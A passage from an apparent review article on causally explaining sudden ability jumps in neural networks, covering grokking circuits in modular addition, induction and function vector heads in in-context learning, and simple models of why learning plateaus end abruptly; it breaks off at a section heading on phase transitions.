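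They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like each one under intervention. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total. Larger networks had more rival explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. No network they trained had exactly one valid circuit with one interpretation.

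Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring researchers to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each one helps people predict or control the network.

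That view may be fine for a finished network, but it causes trouble for explaining a jump, because two circuits that compute the same thing at the end of training may have formed at different times. Researchers who tracked different circuits might then disagree about whether the mechanism appeared before the jump.

The Fourier circuit is less exposed to this problem than the XOR circuits. Méloux and colleagues counted a circuit as valid if it worked alone, even if the rest of the network could also perform the task. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network fails without the key frequencies and that the weights have the form the algorithm requires. But nobody has checked every alternative in a network of that size, so the circuit's uniqueness is still an assumption, though a reasonable one.

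### Following the circuit through training

Knowing the finished circuit allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when its scores contain only the key frequencies. It falls as the Fourier circuit becomes able to do the task.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are missing from the scores. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for sums it had previously memorised.

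In the main network, these measures put dates on the three phases of grokking described earlier:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

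The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs before the test score improved. The improvement came during cleanup, when training removed the memorised sums. The total size of the weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both.

All five seeds went through the same phases and had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they reached the later phases at different times. Nanda and colleagues also mention a version of excluded loss that doesn't require a finished network, in which the loss is computed for each of the 56 frequencies and the highest value is used. This version still works only for a task whose solution somebody already understands.

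Later work has changed the account of the last phase. *ExPLAIND* traces how much each layer and each training step contributed to the final predictions of a similar network. That network memorised its training sums by about step 800 and generalised completely by step 1,939. Two transplant experiments are part of the evidence that the outer layers (the embedding and the decoder) align late in training.

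In the first experiment, the researchers copied the weights of the attention layer and the first layer of neurons from a finished network into a new one, set the other weights randomly, and trained it. The new network generalised within 200 steps, without a memorising phase. In the second, they moved layers from the finished network into its own earlier checkpoints. Moving the embedding and the decoder improved the checkpoints' predictions, while moving other combinations of layers made them worse.

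The second result is difficult to explain if the last phase only removes memorised sums. It suggests the middle layers were already useful and the outer layers still had to learn to work with them. Both descriptions could be right, since the outer layers might lose memorised sums as they align with the middle layers. The researchers say their method of tracing contributions is not designed to explain causes, so the transplants are the more important evidence.

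*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a third account, based on simpler networks with two layers and no attention. It also divides grokking into three stages, but describes the network as starting with a perturbed form of the Fourier representation. Weight decay then prunes the unwanted frequencies until a clean form remains.

### The network before the jump

An explanation of a change has to describe the state before it as well as the state after. At epoch 1,400, the main network could answer about 3,800 sums perfectly and almost none of the others. Some mechanism must have produced those answers, and researchers know far less about it than about the Fourier circuit.

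Most descriptions of the memorising solution are general. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as one that stores the labels it has seen, with little reusable structure. Excluded loss depends on a similar assumption. Nanda and colleagues expected the memorised solution to be spread thinly over many frequencies, so that removing a few would hardly affect it. The measure behaved as they expected, but this result doesn't show how the network stored any particular sum.

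*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) measures how much a network can memorise. It assigns random answers to all 12,769 sums, so there is no rule to learn, and counts how many the network gets right after training. Larger networks memorised more, and the amount varied little between runs of the same size. This measure of capacity doesn't identify the mechanism, because two networks could store the same number of sums in completely different ways.

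Two papers provide some evidence about where the memorising happens. According to *ExPLAIND*, the decoder has the most influence on predictions during memorisation. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a much deeper, 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and used activation patching to find the heads that affected its answers. During memorisation, these heads were scattered across all the layers. After the network generalised, they were concentrated in the first 16 and last 16 layers, and the researchers could bypass the heads in the middle with almost no loss of accuracy. The weights looked like random noise during memorisation and later developed visible blocks and bands.

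These findings reach only the second of the five steps. They identify places in the network that matter for memorised answers, but not what those places do or how they work together. For a training sum such as 17 + 60, nobody can yet point to the weights that favour 77 and explain how they do so. An account that also correctly predicted the memorising network's wrong answers to sums it has never seen would be much more convincing than one that only explained why it gets the training sums right.

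If the network has stored 3,800 unrelated facts, a full account of its contents would be about as long as the list of facts. But researchers could still describe how the network stores them, including how many neurons each sum relies on and what happens when two sums share a neuron.

The missing description matters because existing accounts imply different things about the jump. If memorised sums and the Fourier circuit occupy separate weights, the circuit grew alongside the old mechanism and replaced it. If the network began with a perturbed Fourier representation, as in the two-layer networks, the circuit developed out of the old mechanism, and the network may never have had two separate solutions.

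Researchers could test this by removing the memorising weights halfway through circuit formation and checking whether the network can then add. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they removed everything except the key frequencies from the scores at earlier checkpoints. Accuracy improved, so a partly working circuit was already there. But they filtered the scores, not the weights, so the experiment cannot show whether the weights that stored the memorised sums were also part of the circuit.

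## Step 3: Show that forming the mechanism caused the jump, worked through on in-context learning

Step 2 may provide excellent evidence that the finished network needs a mechanism, but that evidence doesn't show that the ability first appeared because the mechanism formed.

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether the formation of a mechanism caused a jump. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Coincidence in time. The mechanism and the ability appear in the same stretch of training. Some other change could have produced both.
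2. Ablation at later checkpoints. Removing the mechanism removes the ability at every checkpoint from the jump onwards. The ability has therefore needed the mechanism all along, but it may also have needed something else that changed at the same time.
3. Moving the formation. Researchers make the mechanism form earlier, later or not at all, and the jump moves with it. What remains possible is that their change affected the ability by another route.
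4. Transplanting. Researchers put the mechanism into a checkpoint from before the jump and change nothing else. If the ability appears at once, the mechanism was all that the checkpoint lacked.

This order is only a guide, since a careful experiment that shifts the mechanism's formation can provide stronger evidence than a careless transplant. Barez and colleagues describe a general design for such experiments, the forked run, in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint, vary a single factor, and compare the resulting models.

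Researchers have tried all four on in-context learning. They found that the term covers at least two abilities, and that the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

### How an induction head works

If a model with an induction head reads "red fox saw red", with each word as one token, it will tend to predict "fox" next. This takes two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous position and copies the token there into the current one. The position of "fox" then holds both its own token, "fox", and the token before it, "red". The position of "saw" holds "saw" and "fox", and the position of the second "red" holds "red" and "saw".

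The induction head is in the later layer. Any attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each position it can attend to, and attends most where the two match. At the second "red", the induction head's query is "red" and its keys are the copied previous tokens. Only the position of "fox" has "red" as its previous token, so the head attends there. It then copies "fox", which makes "fox" more probable as the next word.

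Neither head stores anything about foxes. The same pair would complete "blurg wix saw blurg" with "wix", so researchers look for induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens twice. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on such strings, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that token more probable. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to that token.

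"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" leaves the previous-token head out of its definition of an induction head, because it is hard to read a mechanism from the weights of a large model. The paper also reports signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2 that produces the same behaviour. In that mechanism, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after that position.

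A head that meets the definition of an induction head can also do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found one that, when the model read a sentence in English, French and German in turn, attended to the matching word in the earlier language. Another handled invented lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. They suggested that such heads match tokens that are similar rather than identical, in which case the same mechanism might account for much more than copying.

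### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, with one training run each, and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They first showed that induction heads formed abruptly about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, in the same window in which the gap between the loss on early and late tokens in the context widened. More than 75 per cent of the final gap appeared in this window. The bump in the loss curve is the only part of training where improvement speeds up.

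They acknowledged two weaknesses in this evidence. They had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so two unrelated changes could easily have happened between the same two checkpoints. A single underlying change could also have produced both the induction heads and the jump in in-context learning. For example, the models might have learned in this window to combine attention heads across layers, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together.

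More frequent checkpoints help a little. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, saved 30 checkpoints within the first billion tokens. (They also found a formula for when the heads form, which Step 5 covers.) Accuracy at completing repeated sequences rose a little later than the heads' prefix-matching scores. We would expect this order if the heads caused the improvement, but the lag could also come from how accuracy is scored. The right token was already moving up the model's ranking when the heads formed, and accuracy improves only when that token ranks first.

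The ablations were stronger evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning, from the start of the window to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models.

Their most informative experiment moved the formation of the heads. They changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the keys at two neighbouring positions:

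new key at position *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns separately for each head. When *s* is close to 0, the key at "fox" is almost the same as the key for "red", so one head can do what normally takes two. With this "smeared key", one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lack. In models with two or more layers, the induction heads and the jump both came earlier.

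This result makes it very unlikely that the heads and the jump merely happen to share a date. But smearing gives every head easy access to the previous token, and other mechanisms could benefit from that as well. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models might have others. Taking all their arguments together, they graded their evidence as follows:

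| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with layers of neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They rated the smeared-key experiment alone as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. So in 2022, it was still a hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, based on correlation and on analogy with small models.

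### Changing heads throughout training

Ablating heads in a fully trained network can make an important one look useless. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) showed this with a two-layer transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Each prompt contained two labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then a third picture that matched one of them. The labels were random in every prompt, so the network could find the right one only by using the examples. For a while it guessed between the two labels and got half the answers right. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent.

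Removing any single second-layer head from the finished network barely lowered its score, by only about one percentage point even for the strongest induction head. Yet when the researchers removed every second-layer head except that one, the network still scored 98 per cent. The heads were doing the same job, so the rest could compensate for the loss of any one.

Singh and colleagues then held chosen parts of the network's activity fixed throughout training, a method they call clamping, whereas ablation at the end only changes the trained network. When they left just one of the eight second-layer heads active from the start, the network still learned the task, whichever head it was, but the jump came later. The network therefore didn't need the other heads to acquire the ability or to keep it, although they affected when it appeared. The researchers also used clamping to separate the parts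 of the induction circuit and study how those parts interact (see Step 4).

Changing the training data can also change when the circuit forms. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimated which training tokens had most to do with the induction circuit of a 3-million-parameter language model. Giving those tokens more weight in training made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Unlike the smeared key, this method leaves the architecture unchanged, but it alters the mixture of text the model learns from, which could affect in-context learning independently of the circuit.

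### Transplanting attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues came closest to performing a transplant in real language models. They used the fifty Pythia runs from Step 1, with models of 14 to 410 million weights. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token, and a model counted as having the ability if it ranked that token first. For each run that succeeded, they compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one before it. These checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so many weights differ between them.

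Baherwani and colleagues transplanted only each head's attention pattern, which determines where the head attends, but not what it copies from there. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint with one head's pattern replaced by its later version, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. After doing this for every head, they took the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced all their patterns at once.

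There were four tasks:

- copying: completing a string of numbers that has already appeared once
- in-context repetition: completing a word, such as "attention", whose pieces have appeared together earlier in the text
- pattern completion: continuing a numbered list
- indirect object identification: finishing a sentence in which John gives something to someone, when the only other person mentioned is Mary

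In the runs shown, the 16 patterns closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and the earlier checkpoint gave the right answer before it would have learned to do so by itself. Patterns from fewer heads closed less of the gap. On the copying task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, which are the two parts of the induction circuit. On the task with John and Mary, one head attended to "John" at the earlier checkpoint and to "Mary" at the later one.

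So the earlier checkpoint could already produce the right answer when it attended to the right place, and it mainly lacked that attention. This account of what changed is much more specific than the observation that induction heads and the ability appear together.

This result calls for caution because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to demonstrate the effect. Picking the best 16 from a large set will produce some improvement even if luck plays a part. Sixteen heads is also a third of those in the 70-million model, compared with about 4 per cent in the 410-million model. Choosing the heads on one prompt and testing them on another would be more convincing. Baherwani and colleagues did check how much the choice depended on the prompt, using different copying prompts in seven runs of the largest model. Of the heads in either of two top-16 lists,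 an average of 23 per cent were in both, compared with about 5 per cent by chance. In one run, the figure was only 7 per cent.

They also discarded heads whose attention to the first token grew at every position, a change that is common during training and hard to interpret. Many of these heads had large effects, so the final 16 are the most influential only among the heads that researchers can interpret.

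A more basic limit is that an attention pattern is the output of a mechanism, not the mechanism itself. In a copying task, a pattern that points to the right token already contains most of the answer, which the later checkpoint computed. A full transplant would move the weights that produce the patterns and then test the model on new prompts. This might fail even if the account is right, because the transplanted weights may depend on other weights that changed in the same 1,000 steps. All the models are also small, and the tasks are simple.

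### A task with a known pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also invented tasks that have one. In one of them, a one-layer transformer reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three input bits, whose positions stay fixed throughout training. The new bit is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If they are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. A network can solve this task easily, but only if it attends to the right three bits.

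The overall loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the network learned the correct inputs for one new bit. At one of these drops, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the right positions. The order and timing varied with the seed.

The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions from the start of training, and the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each new bit depended on eight inputs, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but learned the task in under 1,000 steps with it.

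The second task was a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The network had to attend to those three cells in the previous row. With 512 cells and no hint, it learned nothing in 10,000 steps, but with a hint the initial plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length. Changing the number of possible colouring rules had little effect on the plateau, so the hard part was finding where to attend.

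Patterns that used one input or all of them were the easiest to learn, and those that used about half were the hardest. Having more attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance of finding the pattern. The MLP-Mixer architecture, which learns a fixed way of mixing positions instead of using attention, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the automaton task.

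These experiments show quite directly that learning where to attend caused the delay, because the delay went away when the researchers supplied that information and changed nothing else. The result applies only partly to induction heads, because the right positions in both tasks are the same in every example, whereas an induction head has to attend to a different place in each text. Baherwani and colleagues point out that attention patterns that vary with the text may behave differently.

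### Few-shot learning and function vectors

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between late and early tokens. Most other researchers use the term to mean few-shot learning, which is performing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". "Cairo" is not in the prompt, so a head that only copies cannot produce it.

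Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with another kind, called function vector heads. The output of a function vector head carries a compact code for the task, such as "give the capital". If you add this code to a model's internal activity, the model will often do the task without any useful examples. To find such heads, researchers:

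1. average a head's output over many prompts for the same task
2. shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task
3. replace the head's output on the shuffled prompts with the average, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes

They tested 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. The top 2 per cent of heads of each kind hardly overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the function vector heads had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

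Because of this, anyone who ablates the strongest induction heads will probably remove some function vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt first did this, few-shot accuracy fell, as earlier researchers had found. Then they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as little harm as ablating heads at random. When they instead ablated function vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy still dropped a lot. In all but the smaller models, the difference in loss between late and early tokens depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, although the gap narrowed as size increased.

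One reply is that sparing the function vector heads also spares heads that are fairly good at induction. Singh and colleagues had shown that a few remaining heads can easily compensate for the missing ones, so the small effect of the ablation doesn't prove that induction contributes nothing to few-shot learning.

Model size also matters. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy, so the earlier conclusions may hold for small models. How a model is built seems to matter too. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division of labour in an ordinary model, one that gained layers during training, and one that used the same layers repeatedly. But ablating many induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in the last two than in the ordinary model.

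Timing is a more serious problem. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads only around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so the function vector heads, which matter most to the finished model, formed too late to have started the improvement. Ablating the finished model could not have revealed this.

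### Whether induction heads are a stage towards function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many function vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early, then declined as their function vector scores grew. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head. This suggested that models learn copying first and build the more abstract mechanism from it. If so, the early jump would be a cause of few-shot learning, even though fully trained models hardly use induction heads for it.

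Yin and Steinhardt also considered whether these heads perform induction and something else at once, with their induction scores falling only because their attention serves both functions. Ablating function vector heads with little induction behaviour still did a lot of damage, which is evidence against this reading. Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, which is a problem for the idea that induction is a stage in their development. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads would still develop.

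Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran an experiment close to this. They trained two models with a billion weights each on the same text. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the passage, which was about 32 per cent of tokens. In "red fox saw red fox", for example, the second "fox" is left out. The repeated text is still in the model's input, but training no longer rewards copying it.

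| | Ordinary training | Copying unrewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy when no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

For a third model, the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random. At step 5,000, this model repeated random strings with 93.5 per cent accuracy, so the loss of copying came from which tokens they left out, not how many.

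The last row of the table needs some explanation. In a task such as labelling reviews as positive or negative, the right label usually appears among the examples, so a model can score well by repeating labels it has just seen. When the researchers removed examples with the right label, the ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 65 to 3 per cent, while the other model's rose from 17 to 37 per cent.

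On these stricter prompts, the two models began to improve at about the same point in training. The model with little copying also formed function vector heads, and its few-shot learning depended on them. Models therefore do not have to pass through a stage in which many strong induction heads appear abruptly.

A weaker version of the idea is still possible, because some prefix matching developed gradually in the second model over about 1,800 steps, and function vector heads might have grown out of that. Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that counted similar tokens as repeats. Few-shot accuracy then fell to 10.9 per cent on ordinary prompts and 12.8 per cent on the stricter ones. But this rule left out more than half of all tokens, so the model may have had too little to learn from. The main results come from one seed, though two further seeds and a larger model showed similar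 trends.

Suppressing copying alone doesn't produce abstract answers, either. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), researchers continued training a model with 360 million weights while penalising ten attention heads that favoured a copied answer. These heads almost stopped attending to the text they had been copying, but the model still never produced the correct answer, which it could not get by copying.

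### Which kind of in-context learning has a causal explanation

The causal case is good for the jump that Olsson and colleagues described. Induction heads form in the same window as the jump, in-context learning in small models depends on them afterward, and making them easier to form makes the jump happen earlier. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint and showed that, for particular repeated strings, what it lacked was mostly attention to the right places.

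Şahin and colleagues' results show that the jump is mostly in the ability to continue repeated text. When they trained a model without rewarding copying, the gap between early and late loss didn't suddenly widen. Even in the ordinary model, the sudden widening disappeared when they measured the gap only on tokens that copying cannot predict. Their experiment is weaker evidence than the smeared key that induction heads cause this ability. It removed the reward for the ability itself, and the heads could have gone missing as a result, whereas the smeared key left the training objective unchanged.

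Few-shot learning of answers that aren't in the prompt has no comparable explanation. Function vector heads are necessary for much of it in finished models, but none of these experiments changed when the heads formed or transplanted them into an earlier checkpoint. There is also probably no jump to explain, because Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy rose gradually throughout training, as did function vector scores once they began to rise.

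### The same test for grokking

In modular addition, timing does little to show that the circuit caused the jump, because the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found grows for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rises. Manipulating the jump is easier, and Barez and colleagues report that controlling the overall size of the starting weights can cause or eliminate grokking. But the size of the weights affects the whole network, so this doesn't show which part of the mechanism had to form before the jump could happen.

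A transplant can test whether forming the mechanism caused the jump. In the *ExPLAIND* experiments from Step 2, transplanting the middle layers into a new network removed most of the delay, which suggests that most of the delay is the time those layers take to form. In the finished network's own earlier checkpoints, however, transplanting the outer layers helped instead. The two results are compatible if the middle layers form slowly and the outer layers then align with them fairly quickly.

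The same approach could test whether the slow step is learning to represent numbers as positions on a circle. An investigator would copy only the learned embedding into an untrained network and train it as usual. Learning the embedding accounted for the delay if the new network generalises as soon as it fits its training sums, but not if the delay remains.

This test needs a control because learned weights usually differ in size from random ones, and a change in size alone can remove grokking. The investigator should repeat the transplant with the embedding values shuffled, which keeps their overall size but destroys the circle. The result supports the mechanism only if the intact embedding removes the delay and the shuffled one doesn't.

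## Step 4: Explain why the change is sudden

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so an explanation of a sudden jump has to show how small, smooth steps produce a long plateau and then a fast rise. This can happen even in a model with only two weights.

### When an ability is the product of its parts

Suppose an ability needs two parts, with strengths *a* and *b*, and the network's performance is *ab*, where 1 is perfect. An induction circuit is roughly like this, because neither of its heads is much use without the other. Let the loss be ½(1 − *ab*)². If training follows the slope of the loss continuously, at unit rate, the strengths change as follows:

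d*a*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *ab*)

d*b*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *ab*)

Each part improves at a speed proportional to the strength of the other. If *b* is 0.001, *a* gets a thousandth of the push it would get if *b* were 1. Call the product *p*. Its rate of change is (*a*² + *b*²)(1 − *p*), and if the two parts start equal, they stay equal, so this becomes:

d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

While *p* is small, it doubles about every 0.35 time units. Growing from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand takes almost as long as growing from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, but only the second change would be visible on a graph. If each part starts at 0.001, performance takes about 5.8 time units to reach 10 per cent and only 2.2 more to reach 90 per cent.

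With three parts, the speed of each depends on the product of the other two. If all three have strength *x*, then d*x*/d*t* = *x*²(1 − *x*³). The table compares one, two and three parts that start with the same product, one in a million:

| Parts | Starting strength of each | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 98 | 2.0 |

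The rise takes about the same time in every row, and only the plateau gets longer. The jump with three parts is sudden because the plateau before it is so long, not because anything in the equations changes abruptly.

A capability that needs several parts does not always appear suddenly. Suppose two parts each grow steadily from 0 to 1 and don't affect each other, as in the unfinished program that Krakauer and colleagues describe. Their product reaches 10 per cent after 32 per cent of the time and 90 per cent after 95 per cent of it, which is a gradual rise. With ten such parts, the product reaches those levels after 79 and 99 per cent of the time. A steep rise can come from feedback between a few parts or from a need for many independent ones.

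An experimenter can tell these apart by supplying one part ready-made. With feedback, if *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 0, *b* grows at its full rate from the start, and performance reaches 10 per cent in about 0.1 time units instead of 5.8. Without feedback, *b* would grow no faster than before.

In *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback explains many sudden changes in neural networks, because a network's layers multiply one another in much the same way. They review a test in which a two-layer network learned several skills at once. Each skill was determining whether an odd number of certain bits were 1, and some skills came up more often than others. In the product equations, a more frequent skill grows faster, so the more common skills should jump first. After the researchers fitted the equations to the first skill, the equations also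 predicted the jumps in the others well. But the equations assume that each skill is already built, so they explain when a network starts to use a skill but not how it builds one.

### Three numbers that make an induction head

Singh and colleagues applied the ready-made-part test to a real induction circuit. They divided the work of the two heads described in Step 3 into five operations, counting attending and copying separately, for example.

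The clamping method is called "artificial optogenetics", after the technique neuroscientists use to switch neurons on and off with light. It made it possible to study the formation of each operation separately. The five operations fell into three subcircuits, whose interaction produced the sudden drop in loss.

In 2023, Gautam Reddy proposed a model of an induction head with just three adjustable numbers and chose those numbers by hand. Muşat and colleagues later explained why training would arrive at those numbers.

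Their task gives a network *N* pairs, each with an item and a label, then repeats one of the items, and the network has to produce that item's label. For example, given "K 4, R 9, B 2, R", it should answer 9. Each item and label is a list of *D* random numbers, drawn afresh for every example, so there is nothing to memorise. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output layer. It has 28*D*² weights in total, or 28,672 if *D* is 32.

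Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, however large *D* is. The proof relies on symmetry. If you rotate all the items and labels in the same way, you get another set of examples that was just as likely. The average gradient therefore cannot favour any direction over another, so training can adjust at most two numbers in each block of weights. Weights that start at zero have this symmetry, and training preserves it.

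At the end of training, only three of the 19 numbers were large, and together they form an induction head:

- α controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- β controls how strongly the repeated item attends to the label whose item matches it.
- γ controls how strongly the network outputs what it has retrieved.

When the researchers allowed only these three numbers to change, the training curves looked almost the same and the induction head formed slightly sooner, so changes to the other 16 had not been helping it form.

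The three always develop in the order γ, β, α, the reverse of how the finished circuit uses them. Before the network has learned where to attend, its attention layers return an average of everything in the prompt. This average contains a little of the right label, so the output layer already improves its predictions by using it. Once γ has grown, increasing β also helps, because each label's position also contains a little of its item. α cannot change until β is above zero, and then it grows quickly.

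Muşat and colleagues say a number has emerged when it passes ½. They proved that γ emerges in time proportional to *N*, while β and α take time proportional to *N*². When there are many pairs, doubling their number therefore roughly quadruples the wait.

Their equations also show how sharp the jump is. At the end of the prompt, the share of attention that goes to the right label is

*s*/(*s* + 2*N* − 1), where *s* = exp(β*e*^α/(*e*^α + 2*N* − 2))

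Both α and β are inside exponentials, so steady growth in them eventually has a huge effect. In a numerical solution of the equations for 16 pairs, the loss stays above 90 per cent of its starting value for about 600 time units, then falls below 10 per cent in fewer than 20 more.

All three numbers have passed ½ by about time 450, well before this drop. At that point the right label gets 3.3 per cent of the attention, up from 3.1 per cent at the start. The theorem therefore gives a time on the plateau, not the time of the jump. But for long prompts, the same equations put the jump at about 2.5*N*², so its time is also quadratic in *N*.

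These results rest on several assumptions, and the experiments relaxed only some of them:

| Assumption | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|
| All weights start at zero | An ordinary two-layer transformer with random starting weights ended up with the same induction pattern |
| Each step uses the average loss over all possible examples | Training on batches of 256 or 512 examples gave the predicted weights and the same three large numbers |
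| The data look the same after any rotation | The ordinary transformer used a fixed vocabulary of 32 tokens, but nobody tested natural text |
| The architecture is simplified, with each layer's output kept separate | The ordinary transformer added the outputs together, as usual |
| For the quadratic law only: just three numbers can change, the inputs are all at right angles, and the repeated item always comes from the last pair | The researchers tested the law only with these restrictions in place |

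So there is good evidence for the form of the finished weights in ordinary training, but much less for the quadratic law. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) provides some support for the law. It measured plateaus on a similar task and found that their length grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 (Step 5 covers such fitted laws).

### Why grokking needs a further explanation

In the product model, performance on training examples and on new ones rises together, whereas in grokking the two rise at very different times. Nam and colleagues note that their account of sudden abilities does not cover this gap. Explaining grokking also requires showing why training first produces a solution that fails on new examples, and why it later replaces that solution.

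One explanation for the sudden change depends on the difference between lazy and rich training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) defines lazy training as a regime in which the weights barely change and the network's internal representations stay essentially fixed. The network still learns, because many tiny changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the output. In rich training, also called feature learning, the representations adapt to the task.

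*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares lazy training to a material that stretches slightly under a small force, and rich training to one that deforms permanently under a large force. It illustrates the difference with a 200-neuron network that learns to imitate a three-neuron network. Only a multiplier on the larger network's output varies. When the multiplier is 0.1, the neurons turn until they line up with the three target neurons, but when it is 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls. A large multiplier makes training lazy because a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot.

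### Grokking as a late start to feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network groks when it fits its training data lazily and learns useful features only later. They expect this under three conditions:

- The network's starting features suit the task badly.
- There is enough data to generalise eventually, but not so much that fitting the training data already means generalising.
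- Training starts out lazy.

One test of the idea used a network with one hidden layer, which had to learn the square of the input's position along a single direction. With *D* input dimensions, a lazy network needs on the order of *D*² examples to learn this, while a network that learns features needs only on the order of *D*. For 100 dimensions, grokking should therefore be possible somewhere between about 100 and 10,000 examples.

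Increasing the output multiplier lengthened the delay, and reducing it removed grokking altogether. The same adjustment gradually removed grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This is evidence that laziness causes the delay, but we can't tell which features had to form by changing the multiplier, just as we can't by changing the size of the starting weights (Step 3).

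*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the two stages mathematically. Training first moves quickly to the solution a lazy network would find. It then drifts slowly among the many solutions that fit the training data equally well, towards one with better features.

This account explains delay better than suddenness, because a slow drift could improve the test score gradually. A steep rise would require something more, such as feedback between layers once features begin to form, or a score that counts an answer only when it is completely right. Kumar and colleagues mostly track the loss because accuracy can be misleading.

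### Grokking as a first-order phase transition

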